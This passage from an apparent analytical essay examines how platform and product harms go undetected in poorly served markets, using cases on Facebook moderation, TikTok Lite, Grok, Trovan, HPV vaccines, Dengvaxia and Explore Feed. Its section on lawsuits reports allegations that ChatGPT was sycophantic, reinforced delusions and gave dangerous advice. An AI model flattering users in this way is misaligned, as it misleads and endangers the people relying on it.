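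The appeals are also poor evidence of harm that Facebook ignored, because in 94% of cases the user wanted content restored, usually their own. If the split was the same everywhere, users in sub-Saharan Africa made only about 1,100 requests to remove something in 14 months. People notice when a platform deletes their post, but the target of a threat may never see it or may be afraid to draw more attention to it.

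Whether users know about the channel probably matters too. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. Its hate speech complaints came mainly from France, followed by Belgium and Italy, according to Davies (2026). Germany ranked lower despite having four times as many Facebook users as Belgium, but it also has its own dispute body.

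### Myanmar, Afghanistan and Ethiopia

Inquiries and internal documents can show what happened to user reports that company statistics leave out. The best-known case is Myanmar, where soldiers and civilians used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, before and during the army's 2017 campaign against them. Global Witness, a campaign group, says the violence killed thousands and displaced nearly 900,000 people.

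In its 2018 report, the UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar describes trying to get a Facebook post removed. The post called a human rights defender a traitor for allegedly cooperating with the mission, and some people had replied that he should be killed. The mission reported the post four times, and each time Facebook answered that the post didn't break its rules. Facebook removed it weeks later, after the mission went through a personal contact at the company. Months afterwards, the mission found at least 16 copies still in circulation.

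In this case, the complainants had noticed the harm, knew which post was responsible and had kept a record. An ordinary user with the same complaint would have had no contact at Facebook.

Facebook also commissioned BSR, a consultancy, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. When it published the assessment in November 2018, the company agreed that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence. One difficulty was that many phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi, a non-standard encoding of Burmese letters, which made posts harder for software to read.

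In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked thousands of internal documents. According to one report on Afghanistan, Facebook had acted on an estimated 0.23% of the hate speech there over 30 days, and the translation of its reporting process into local languages had serious gaps. According to another internal document, Facebook acted on an estimated 3% to 5% of hate speech overall. On those figures, Facebook was 13 to 22 times less likely to act on hate speech in Afghanistan than on hate speech overall.

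That is close to the difference between the 10% and 1% capture rates in the earlier chatbot example, but it doesn't measure quite the same thing, because Facebook can act on posts nobody reported and ignore posts many people reported. The two estimates may also use different methods. Facebook objected that removal rates were the wrong measure because it also limits how many people see hateful posts.

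Citing the leaked documents, Reuters reported that in 2020 Facebook had no automated filter for hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, two of Ethiopia's most widely spoken languages. Facebook replied that it had since added filters for both. By 2022 it was describing its work in Ethiopia as "industry-leading", according to Global Witness, which decided to test the claim.

### Advertisements with known answers

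Global Witness wrote 12 advertisements in Amharic, using real examples of hate speech that incited violence, and submitted them to Facebook, which approved all 12. Meta said it should not have approved them. Global Witness then submitted two more, and Facebook approved those too.

Tests like this measure detection directly. Unlike a platform counting complaints, the testers know how many of the test advertisements break the rules, so they can calculate the share that the platform catches. The platform reviews advertisements before they run, so testers can withdraw them before the public sees them. They can also translate the same text to compare languages without changing the content.

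| Place | Advertisements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 8 in Burmese | Facebook approved all 8 |
| Ethiopia | 12 in Amharic, then 2 more | Facebook approved all 14 |
| Kenya | 10 in Swahili, 10 in English | Facebook approved the Swahili ones at once, but at first rejected some of the English ones |
| South Africa | 10 in English, 10 in Afrikaans, 9 in Xhosa, 9 in Zulu | Facebook rejected one in English and Afrikaans; TikTok and YouTube approved everything |

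WHYY's *In a 3rd test, Facebook still fails to block hate speech* reported that Facebook rejected English advertisements in Kenya for bad grammar and profanity, not for hate speech. Meta invited the testers to correct the advertisements. Facebook's English filter therefore reacted to some of the wording, while the Swahili versions passed without objection.

The samples are small. If the advertisements are independent, 12 approvals out of 12 are compatible with a true detection rate of up to 22%, and 8 out of 8 with a rate of up to 31%. In the South African test, Facebook rejected 2 of 20 advertisements in English and Afrikaans and none of 18 in Xhosa and Zulu. If language made no difference, there would still be a 27% chance that both rejections were in English or Afrikaans. A tester would need about 20 advertisements in each language to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate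 of 50% from one of 10%, and about 60 to distinguish 30% from 10%.

These tests show that detection was poor in several African and Asian languages, but not that it was much better in English. In South Africa, reviewers or filters on all three platforms also missed nearly every English advertisement.

The testers also chose easy cases. Rosie Sharpe of Global Witness told PBS that the Ethiopian advertisements contained no coded language and should have been the simplest for Facebook to detect. Filters would probably do worse on slang or veiled threats. But advertisement review is separate from the moderation of ordinary posts and relies mostly on automation, so the results do not show what would happen to a post that 50 people had reported. The tests date from 2022 and 2023, and the filters have changed since then.

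### What users and moderators describe in four languages

Interviews can show what happens to a report after someone sends it. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares four studies by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group. The studies cover Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua (a family of indigenous South American languages). The researchers interviewed users, moderators and company staff, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries.

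About 67% of survey respondents had reported a post, so most knew how to complain, but many never learned what the platform did about their report. Tamil speakers were the most likely to say that platforms ignored their reports, while Kiswahili speakers described better results. The survey had no comparison group of English speakers, who might also feel ignored, and its respondents were not a random sample of each country.

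According to moderators, reports also fail because platforms' rules are often untranslated or omit matters of local importance. Tamil users said platforms failed to act on caste-based harassment because American rules did not list caste as a protected characteristic. For Quechua, the company's rules had been translated from English to Spanish and then to Quechua. Former moderators said they left some harmful posts up because the insults had no Spanish equivalent and so matched no rule.

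One company machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish before reviewing them. Language researchers told Elswah and colleagues that the technology was not ready for this. Moderators in the Tamil study reviewed posts that software had translated into English, and nobody told them the original language. If a translation turns a threat into nonsense, the moderator has no reason to suspect anything is missing.

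Moderators sometimes need to know local usage as well as the language. Contractors asked Tunisians to review posts from the Gulf, in a dialect they knew less well, and mostly hired Kenyans to review Kiswahili posts, including those from Tanzania. Moderators handled 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves 25 to 36 seconds for each in a seven-hour working day.

Poor moderation also removes harmless posts. In the survey, 58% of Tamil speakers said a platform had removed or restricted something they posted, compared with 42% of Quechua speakers, 41% of Maghrebi Arabic speakers and 22% of Kiswahili speakers. Some Quechua speakers, however, deliberately posted in Quechua because they expected moderators to miss content that would have been caught in Spanish.

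When normal reporting failed, users in North and East Africa organised groups to report the same post at once, or asked a campaign organisation with contacts at the company to intervene. Both methods can get a harmful post removed, but they distort report counts. A thousand coordinated reports may concern a single post or be an attempt to silence someone, while a serious complaint from an isolated user counts as one report.

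JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, instead assigns moderators to posts from their own country and relies less on automation. Its users seem more satisfied, but it has only about three million, and the method would be expensive for a platform with billions.

### Fewer reviewers and more automation

Since these studies, TikTok and Meta have cut their moderation staff in Europe. TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). Automated systems made 94% of its removals without human review. Social Media Today reported that Meta's EU total fell from about 7,700 in its previous report to about 5,900. About two-thirds of Meta's reviewers in 2025 worked in Spanish or Portuguese, so the fall in the total does not show how many reviewers Meta cut in smaller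 languages.

Meta is replacing some of this work with newer AI systems, which may read small languages better than older filters did. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* states that the company mistakenly removed less than 0.1% of content on Facebook and Instagram. But that figure is a share of everything posted, and it leaves out harmful posts that stayed up. Repeating a test like the one in Ethiopia with more examples would better show whether the new systems can read Amharic.

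In October 2025, the European Commission also preliminarily found that Meta's mechanisms for reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions did not comply with the Digital Services Act, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

Meta's figures for the first half of 2026 show 19% fewer hate speech reports on Facebook in the EU than in the previous six months, and 30% fewer for bullying and harassment. Social Media Today suggests that people may be using Facebook less, although the number of monthly users hardly changed. Other possible explanations are that there was less abuse or that people stopped bothering to report it. Meta could find out by having people who read each language check a random sample of posts.

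## What a free press and access to courts add

When a platform ignores a report, the person who sent it may still be able to go to a journalist, a court or a regulator. These outsiders can find a harm that the developer doesn't know about, make a known harm public, or force the developer to respond. A staged rollout depends most on finding harms, because a developer cannot pause over a harm it has not heard of. Forcing a response matters when the developer already knows about the harm but would rather expand.

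In the earlier example of 50 harmed chatbot users, the developer had a 61% chance of hearing nothing with a 1% capture rate. Suppose each harmed person also has a 2% chance of getting the story into a newspaper that the developer reads. If the two routes are independent, the chance of hearing nothing falls to about 22%. Publicity could also help other people recognise what happened to them. If it raised the capture rate for the remaining cases to 10%, the developer could expect about five more reports. Publicity would also attract more complaints about problems with other causes.

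### What newspaper studies measure

Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, compared 16 large Indian states between 1958 and 1992. They asked whether state governments did more for people hit by crop failures and floods where newspaper circulation was higher. In simplified form, their model is:

*g* = α + β + δ*s* + γ*sz* + φ*z* + *u*

Here *g* is the help a state gave in a given year, measured as public food distribution or spending on disaster relief, *s* is the size of the shock, and *z* is newspaper circulation. The terms α and β account for lasting differences between states and for events that affected the whole country in one year, and *u* is everything left over. The most important coefficient is γ, which shows whether a government responded more to the same shock when newspaper circulation was higher.

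States with higher newspaper circulation responded more to falls in food production. When production fell by 10%, a state with median circulation distributed 1% more food, while a state at the 75th percentile distributed 2.3% more. In general, 1% higher circulation was also associated with 2.4% more food distribution and 5.5% more relief spending. Taken literally, the relief spending figure means that 10% higher circulation would raise spending by about 69%, which is hard to believe, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

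Only newspapers in languages other than English and Hindi showed this link. Besley and Burgess suggest that regional papers report more local events and reach more of the people who depend on state help. The difference between languages also makes general social development a less likely explanation, since development would presumably raise English and Hindi circulation too. A developer that monitors India through its English-language press may miss harm that regional papers report.

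But the study provides little evidence about how harm is detected. In Besley and Burgess's theory, voters learn from newspapers whether politicians helped, and politicians help because they want to be re-elected. Officials could learn of a failed harvest without newspapers, since famine codes dating from the 1880s already required local administrators to watch for falling food production and rising prices. Newspapers probably helped mainly by putting politicians at risk of losing votes if they ignored a problem they could already see.

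*When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) studied companies instead of governments. It identified 33 closures of American daily newspapers, which affected 1,357 company sites in 49 counties, and compared changes in violations and penalties at those sites with changes at sites in places that had not lost a newspaper. The data covered offences penalised by 44 federal agencies, from unsafe workplaces to fraud against the government. In the three years after a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%.

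A declining local economy could both close a newspaper and tempt companies to cut corners, so Heese and colleagues tested for this in several ways. The rise in misconduct after closures was concentrated in counties that had only one newspaper to lose, and among large or heavily covered companies, which the press would have watched most closely. Misconduct also rose after closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, which took classified advertising from newspapers. These checks make it fairly convincing that losing a newspaper itself increases misconduct.

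That effect, however, is mostly deterrence. Recorded violations, like complaints, depend on how many occur and what share is detected. Losing a newspaper may increase the true number, because companies are less afraid of exposure, and reduce the share detected, because nobody tips off the agency. The study measures only the combined result. A 1.1% rise in recorded violations would mean a 1.1% rise in true violations if a closure had no effect on detection, but a rise of about 12% if it reduced the share detected by 10%. Heese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe undetected violations and call their estimates a likely lower bound.

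Neither study followed a new product, and both used annual data. Heese and colleagues found a significant effect in the two years after a newspaper closed, but not in the year it closed. A rollout as fast as ChatGPT Go's would be over before such an effect appeared. The American companies still faced federal inspectors after the newspaper closed, whereas an early market may have neither a newspaper nor inspectors.

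Newspapers sometimes find harm themselves. The *Rocky Mountain News* in Denver broke the story of fraud at Qwest, a local telephone company, about a year before the US financial regulator took action. Journalists also exposed Facebook's Explore Feed test, which changed how users in a handful of small countries saw news. But local papers have reasons to hold back, since they may depend on a large employer for advertising and on its workers for subscriptions. Foreign coverage can sometimes compensate. Heese and colleagues cite research in which criticism in the British and American press led Russian companies to improve how they were run, although another study found that companies did not change executives' pay after press coverage.

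### What a lawsuit brings out

A court can order a company to hand over documents that a journalist would usually have to persuade an insider to provide. In the United States, if a judge lets a case proceed, each side can use discovery to demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath. In a case about a chatbot, those documents might include safety tests, warnings from staff and records of complaints. The parties often have to keep this material confidential unless it becomes evidence in open court, so the plaintiff may see it long before anyone else outside the company does.

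American officials can also demand documents before suing. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. It covers advertising, health data, how ChatGPT keeps users engaged, and how it treats children and older people, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. It also covers sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would engage constructively.

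By then several other cases were under way. In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven suits in California on behalf of teenagers and adults, some of whom had died. The suits alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, too soon and despite internal warnings about sycophancy (MLex, *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025). In January 2026 Kentucky brought the first state case over chatbot harm, against Character.AI, a company whose users talk to customised characters (Bloomberg Law, *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit*, 2026). On 1 June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI.

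Florida's complaint against OpenAI shows how press reporting can support a lawsuit. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, the complaint relies partly on published research, including a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Florida also alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings, and discovery could confirm or refute that claim.

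On 14 October 2026 Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. They want penalties, damages and court orders to change the product, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect, but that it has age-specific protections many competitors lack, including parental controls and break reminders. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company also wants rules that cover the whole industry and "not just one company".

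These are still allegations, and they came too late to inform the rollout of ChatGPT Go. The suits also did not reveal sycophancy, which OpenAI had acknowledged in GPT-4o in April 2025, about seven months before the California cases. They will probably be most useful for showing what the company knew and when, and for making it expensive to ignore such knowledge next time. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the states sued OpenAI. A settlement that large can change what a company does even if it keeps some of the evidence out of court.

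Discovery also depends on what a company has written down. If OpenAI never measured how often ChatGPT gives bad medical advice in Lao, a court cannot order it to hand over the results. The American states that are suing also have little reason to ask for such results, because they are suing on behalf of their own residents. Their lawsuits may expose a fault that affects users everywhere, but probably not one that occurs only in a language few Americans speak.

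### A Kenyan case about harm in Ethiopia

Where local courts offer little hope, people may try to sue in another country. In October 2021, Facebook users accused Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor in Ethiopia, of links to Tigrayan rebels. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead. His son, Abrham Meareg, says he repeatedly asked Facebook to remove the posts and that the company did nothing, according to *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026).

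Ethiopian newspapers were a poor alternative. Experts told Meta's Oversight Board that local media barely covered the areas affected by the war, so people shared news on Facebook instead (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). Facebook was therefore both the alleged source of the harm and one of the few places to report it. Meta says it invests heavily in moderation and works with local experts, but some of its Ethiopian partners told journalists that the company was complacent about the posts they flagged.

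In December 2022 Meareg sued Meta in Kenya, together with Fisseha Tekle, another Ethiopian targeted in Facebook posts, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. They allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred during the war. Meta asked the High Court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no staff or infrastructure in Kenya, that the harm happened elsewhere, and that Facebook's terms of service send such disputes to American courts.

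The High Court rejected these arguments on 3 April 2025. Facebook had used a content review centre in Nairobi, which gave the case a link to Kenya. The parties disputed how much the centre had to do with the posts, a question left for trial, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025). The judge referred the case to a bench of at least three judges because it raised new constitutional questions. Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025) reported that Meta had asked for permission to appeal.

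The ruling let the plaintiffs take their case to court but did not decide whether Meta was responsible. The High Court scheduled another hearing for 12 November 2026 on whether the plaintiffs could add new evidence. Nearly four years after they filed, no court had heard the substance of their case.

The plaintiffs could use this route partly because a contractor reviewed posts in Nairobi. Local courts might have a weaker link to a developer that serves an early market entirely from abroad. Governments may also be reluctant to help. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs. Still, African courts sometimes act against foreign platforms. In September 2026, a Lagos judge ruled against Meta over its use of Nigerians' data for advertising, ordered it to pay $100,000 and gave it eight weeks to comply (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian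 privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*).

### Stopping a product before anyone proves harm

Regulators can move much faster if the law requires a company to assess risks before a launch. In April 2024 TikTok released TikTok Lite, a smaller version of its app, in France and Spain. Users could earn points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for gift cards.

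On 17 April the European Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to provide its risk assessment. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to complete one before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on risks such as harm to mental health. TikTok missed the deadline and an extension, according to *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok* (Lacourt, 2024). The Commission opened formal proceedings on 22 April and warned that it might suspend the rewards. Two days later it acknowledged that TikTok had suspended them voluntarily.

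On 5 August, 105 days after the proceedings began, the Commission made binding TikTok's promise to permanently withdraw the rewards from the EU, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024). TikTok did not admit breaking the law. It said that only verified adults could earn rewards and that it capped them at about one euro a day, as ABC News' *TikTok agrees to withdraw rewards feature after EU raised concerns* reported. The Commission doubted that the age checks worked.

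The Commission acted because the risk assessment was missing. It suspected that the rewards were addictive but did not wait for users to become addicted, complain and persuade a doctor or court that TikTok was to blame. A regulator can notice a missing document even where hardly anyone complains, so this kind of rule can protect people there, provided that the regulator checks and has the power to stop the launch.

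TikTok withdrew the rewards so early that the case never established whether they were addictive, and regulators elsewhere gained no evidence about the harm. TikTok's commitment applies only in the EU. A company can also satisfy a rule like this with an assessment that looks thorough but overlooks the harm that matters.

### The first countries to restrict Grok

Poorer countries sometimes act before richer ones. In January 2026 people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. On 10 January Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed the next day. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. When Indonesia acted, officials in Europe had condemned the images and some regulators had opened inquiries,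 but none had blocked the chatbot.

xAI had already limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers while it tried to fix the safeguards, as The Guardian's *Indonesia blocks Musk's Grok chatbot due to risk of pornographic content* (2026) reported. Malaysia's communications regulator had also asked xAI and X, which carries Grok, for stronger protection. X's replies on 7 and 9 January "relied primarily on user-initiated reporting mechanisms", the regulator said in a statement quoted in The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026). It judged this insufficient and restricted access until X and xAI put effective safeguards in place. In other words, the regulator refused to let the company rely on complaints, because a complaint about such an image comes after the person in it has suffered the harm.

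All three countries are much poorer than most of western Europe, so national income is an unreliable proxy for readiness to act. Besley and Burgess similarly found that an Indian state's income had no detectable effect on how much food or disaster relief its government provided. A developer could be wrong to expect little scrutiny in Indonesia, the second country to receive ChatGPT Go.

Indonesia and Malaysia could have blocked Grok quickly even without good complaint channels. Both have strict laws on pornography and governments that are used to blocking websites, and they might have acted more slowly on a faulty credit score. The harm was also unusually easy to find, because users posted many of the images publicly on X and the international press had been covering them for days. Officials could not have seen a chatbot give a parent the wrong dose for a sick child in a private conversation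 just by opening the app.

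## Case histories of products tried first where complaint was hard

In the five cases below, the harm or suspected harm was harder to see than Grok's public images, and most of the people who received the products early had no easy way to complain. Explore Feed, a redesigned news feed, and Worldcoin's eye scanner came closest to a staged regional rollout. The antibiotic Trovan was given in a clinical trial, one vaccine in a demonstration project, and another vaccine in a government campaign.

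### Trovan in Kano, 1996

During a meningitis epidemic that killed more than 15,000 Africans, Pfizer researchers tested Trovan, an antibiotic not yet on sale in the United States, on children with the disease at a hospital in Kano, in northern Nigeria. About 200 children took part, according to the economics paper *We are not guinea pigs* (2021). Nearly 100 of them received Trovan and the rest an established drug. Five children died after taking Trovan and six after taking the other drug, according to *Panel faults Pfizer in 1996 Nigerian drug trial*, a *Washington Post* report reprinted in Deseret News.

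Staff of Doctors Without Borders, a medical charity, were treating children in the same hospital with a proven antibiotic. They immediately told Pfizer and the local authorities about their concerns, according to Doctors Without Borders' *Pfizer Falsely Claims MSF Involvement in the Company's Unethical 1996 Drug Trials*, but Pfizer continued the trial. The public learned of the trial only on 17 December 2000, more than four and a half years later, when the *Post* published its investigation.

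Nigeria was under military rule until 1999, which may explain part of the delay. Families who later sued Pfizer alleged that the government had silenced critics of the trial. Pfizer's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2009), which asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, argued that the families were describing self-censorship by people who thought the dictatorship would not tolerate criticism. The difference hardly matters for detecting harm, since critics would have stayed quiet in either case.

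The *Post* needed 11 months and a large team for its investigation, which covered drug trials in a dozen countries. Joe Stephens, one of the reporters, described the work in a 2001 article that IRE (2019), an association of investigative journalists, has put online. Stephens obtained Pfizer's report on the trial, then flew to Nigeria and arrived unannounced at the office of the local doctor Pfizer had named as its lead investigator. Nigerian newspapers published almost 100 articles about the trial in the months that followed. The trial had taken place in their own country in 1996, but they did not have the documents then.

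The reporters uncovered serious misconduct, but they did not show that Trovan had killed anyone. Five of about 100 children on Trovan died, compared with six of a similar number in the comparison group. That is no sign of extra risk, but the groups were small, and the figures are compatible with anything from about seven fewer deaths per 100 children on Trovan to about five more. The evidence about how the researchers ran the trial is much stronger. The local doctor admitted writing a letter of ethical approval after the trial and backdating it to a week before the start. Pfizer submitted the letter to the FDA, whose inspectors rarely visited foreign sites. Pfizer later said that it regretted the letter and had believed at the time that the approval was genuine. It maintains that the Nigerian government knew of the trial, that parents consented verbally, and that Trovan saved lives.

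None of this came out in time to affect the drug's expansion. The FDA approved Trovan for adults in 1997, and it quickly became one of the most prescribed antibiotics in the United States. In 1999, after reports of liver damage and deaths, the agency severely restricted it, and European regulators banned it. Even with perfect reporting, the Kano trial was very unlikely to reveal this risk. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 100,000, the chance of at least one case among 100 children is 0.1%.

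A Nigerian government panel concluded that Pfizer had run an illegal trial, but the panel's report was not released for five years, until someone gave the *Post* a copy in 2006. Pfizer agreed to a $75 million settlement with Kano state in July 2009. It was still paying compensation in November 2014, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pfizer lawsuit (re administration of experimental drug in Nigeria, filed in Nigeria)*.

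### The HPV vaccine project in India, 2009–2010

Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes most cervical cancer, and two vaccines against the virus were on sale in India by the end of 2008. PATH, an American health charity, wanted to find out how the government could best deliver them. From July 2009, state health workers gave one of the vaccines, Gardasil, to 14,091 girls aged 10 to 14 in Khammam district, Andhra Pradesh. From August, they gave the other, Cervarix, to 10,686 girls in Vadodara district, Gujarat.

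Local newspapers then reported that some of the girls had died. *Indian MPs criticise HPV vaccination project for ethical violations* (Mudur) reports that health activists and women's groups had also found irregularities in the consent forms and asked the government to investigate in early 2010. A parliamentary committee took up the matter on 6 April. The states stopped vaccinating in March or April (official documents give different months), about eight months after the first injections.

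An inquiry appointed by the health ministry counted seven deaths. Autopsies confirmed that two girls died of insecticide poisoning. A third girl drowned, a fourth had malaria and severe anaemia, and a fifth probably died of a snake bite. Doctors could not establish why the other two died, one after a week of fever and one within hours of a sudden headache. The girls lived in different villages and fell ill or had their accidents between 18 and 97 days after their last dose. The inquiry concluded in its *Final Report of the Committee appointed by the Govt. of India* (2011) that the deaths were "most probably unrelated to the vaccine".

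A rough calculation from the inquiry's figures supports that view. About one Indian child in 1,000 in this age group dies each year, so we would expect about 17 of the 24,777 girls to die in eight months even without the vaccine. Seven deaths is well below that, so either these girls were healthier than average or the project missed some deaths.

The project could easily have missed some harms. It had no control group and no follow-up of its own, and relied on the routine system for reporting reactions to childhood vaccines. In Vadodara that system had recorded one death in 2007 and no other adverse event. Health workers learned of at least two of the Khammam deaths only when they were arranging the girls' next dose. The report of one death in Gujarat took almost five months to reach the district office.

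Minor reactions give a direct estimate of the capture rate. In clinical trials, 84% of people who received an HPV vaccine had pain where the needle went in. At that rate, about 20,800 of the girls would have had a sore arm, but the registers for the two districts list only 40 reports of soreness or arm pain, a capture rate of about 0.2%. Few girls would report a sore arm unless someone asked, and nobody gave them the diary cards that trials use for this, so the figure is weak evidence of how many serious reactions went unreported. But one of the inquiry's experts thought it cast doubt on the records of serious cases as well.

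The consent process was also poor. In Andhra Pradesh, hostel wardens and head teachers signed 2,763 of the consent forms, about 19%, in place of parents. An expert who checked 100 forms found that 69 had no witness's signature. According to the Parliament of India's *Alleged Irregularities in the Conduct of Studies using Human Papilloma Virus (HPV)* (2013), the two ethics committees overseeing the project met to review it only after the press had reported the deaths.

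The parliamentary committee was much harsher than the health ministry's inquiry, which had found no major ethical violation. The committee pointed out that one member of the inquiry headed a hospital department where Gardasil's manufacturer was paying for a trial. It also argued that nobody could rule out the vaccine as a cause of suicide. This argument is weak, because the committee offered no evidence of a link, and the inquiry's records show that poisoning was fairly common among girls in the district. PATH (2013) denied that the vaccines had caused the deaths. It also denied that the project was a safety trial, although four of the project's five main outcome measures concerned adverse events.

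Peru and Uganda, which took part in the same international project, went on to vaccinate girls nationwide. India began its own national campaign only on 28 February 2026, and aims to reach 11.5 million 14-year-olds, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Cervical Cancer Vaccination Campaign Launched* (2026). The suspension almost 16 years earlier was probably not the only reason for the delay, but the delay matters because a quarter of the world's deaths from cervical cancer occur in India (Padma, *India, home to 25% of the world’s cervical cancer deaths, launches nationwide*, 2026). A project that collects too little information to show that deaths are coincidental can delay a useful product as well as fail to detect a dangerous one.

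### Dengvaxia in the Philippines, 2016–2017

In April 2016 the Philippines began the first public vaccination campaign against dengue, a viral fever spread by mosquitoes. The campaign gave Dengvaxia, a vaccine made by the French company Sanofi, to more than 800,000 schoolchildren aged nine and over.

Dengue is unusual because a second infection is often worse than the first. Antibodies from one type of the virus can help another type enter cells. In a child who has never had dengue, the vaccine can act like a silent first infection, so the child's first real infection behaves like a second one. The vaccine mostly protects children who have already had a first infection.

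There were early hints of this danger in Sanofi's Asian trial. In its third year, vaccinated children aged two to five were admitted to hospital with dengue about seven times as often as unvaccinated ones, though there were only 16 cases in all. Sanofi then sought approval only for people aged nine and over. But the real risk factor was never having had dengue, and some nine-year-olds haven't had it. The Filipino doctors Antonio and Leonila Dans and the American dengue researcher Scott Halstead warned of the danger around the time the campaign began.

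To settle the question, Sanofi had to know which trial participants had already had dengue before vaccination, but it had taken blood beforehand from only a minority. It did have samples from nearly everyone a month after the last dose. An ordinary antibody test on those samples could not have distinguished infection from vaccination, because the vaccine also produces dengue antibodies. But Dengvaxia is built on the yellow fever vaccine virus and lacks dengue's NS1 protein, so antibodies to that protein indicate a natural infection. Researchers used a new test for these antibodies to infer which children had had dengue before vaccination.

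Sridhar and colleagues (2018) published the results in *Effect of Dengue Serostatus on Dengue Vaccine Safety and Efficacy*. The table shows the share of participants aged 9 to 16 who were hospitalized with dengue over five years.

| Before vaccination | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Never had dengue | 1.57% | 1.09% |
| Had already had dengue | 0.38% | 1.88% |

The increase in the top row could be due to chance, but the same analysis found a clear increase when it included younger children. Sanofi announced the problem on 29 November 2017, nearly 20 months after the campaign began. The Philippines suspended vaccination two days later and withdrew the vaccine's licence in 2019.

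Better complaint channels would probably not have revealed this harm, because no parent or doctor could tell which of the sick children would have stayed well without the vaccine. Suppose that 10% of 800,000 vaccinated children had never had dengue, and that the trial's rates applied to all 800,000. Over five years the vaccine would cause about 380 extra hospital admissions among the children who had never had dengue and prevent about 10,800 among the rest. Total admissions would fall from about 14,400 to 4,000, and a health department with a complete record of cases would conclude that the vaccine worked extremely well.

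After the announcement, parents and public lawyers blamed the vaccine for many deaths, mostly without good evidence. *Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (Larson et al., 2018) found that the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93% in 2015 to 32% in 2018. Elsewhere, regulators limited Dengvaxia to people who had already had dengue, and Sanofi has since stopped making it for lack of demand.

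### Facebook's Explore Feed, 2017–2018

On 19 October 2017, Facebook split the news feed in two for users in Sri Lanka, Bolivia, Slovakia, Serbia, Guatemala and Cambodia. Advertisements and posts from friends stayed in the main feed. Facebook moved posts from news outlets, charities, political parties and other organisations to a separate page called Explore Feed, unless the organisation paid to promote them.

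Within days of the start of Facebook's test, Filip Struhárik, a journalist at the Slovak newspaper *Denník N*, wrote in a blog post that it had caused the biggest drop in Facebook reach his newspaper had ever seen. Nieman Lab's *When a Facebook test moves news stories to a separate feed* (2017) collected figures from other publishers a week after the test began. In Guatemala, traffic fell by 66% at the news site Soy502 and by 57% at the magazine *Nómada*. The Cambodian site Khmerload lost half its reach.

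The publishers could measure the harm without Facebook's help, because their traffic counters had recorded ordinary weeks and the drop was too large and sudden to mistake for chance. They also had readers and contacts at newspapers abroad. Even so, the head of Khmerload learned the cause from press coverage two days into the test, and the director of the Guatemalan site Plaza Pública learned it from Facebook's public reply to critics.

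Readers also lost something, but when Khmerload surveyed its users, most seemed unaware that its posts had left their main feed, and they could not easily complain about articles they never saw. A Cambodian social media analyst thought a one-hour outage would have angered people far more, according to Global Voices' *Facebook's ‘Explore Feed’ Experiment Is Hurting Small Businesses, NGOs, and Political Groups*. Yet the loss mattered, because Cambodia had an election coming and its government had been closing critical media, which left readers few other places to find independent news.

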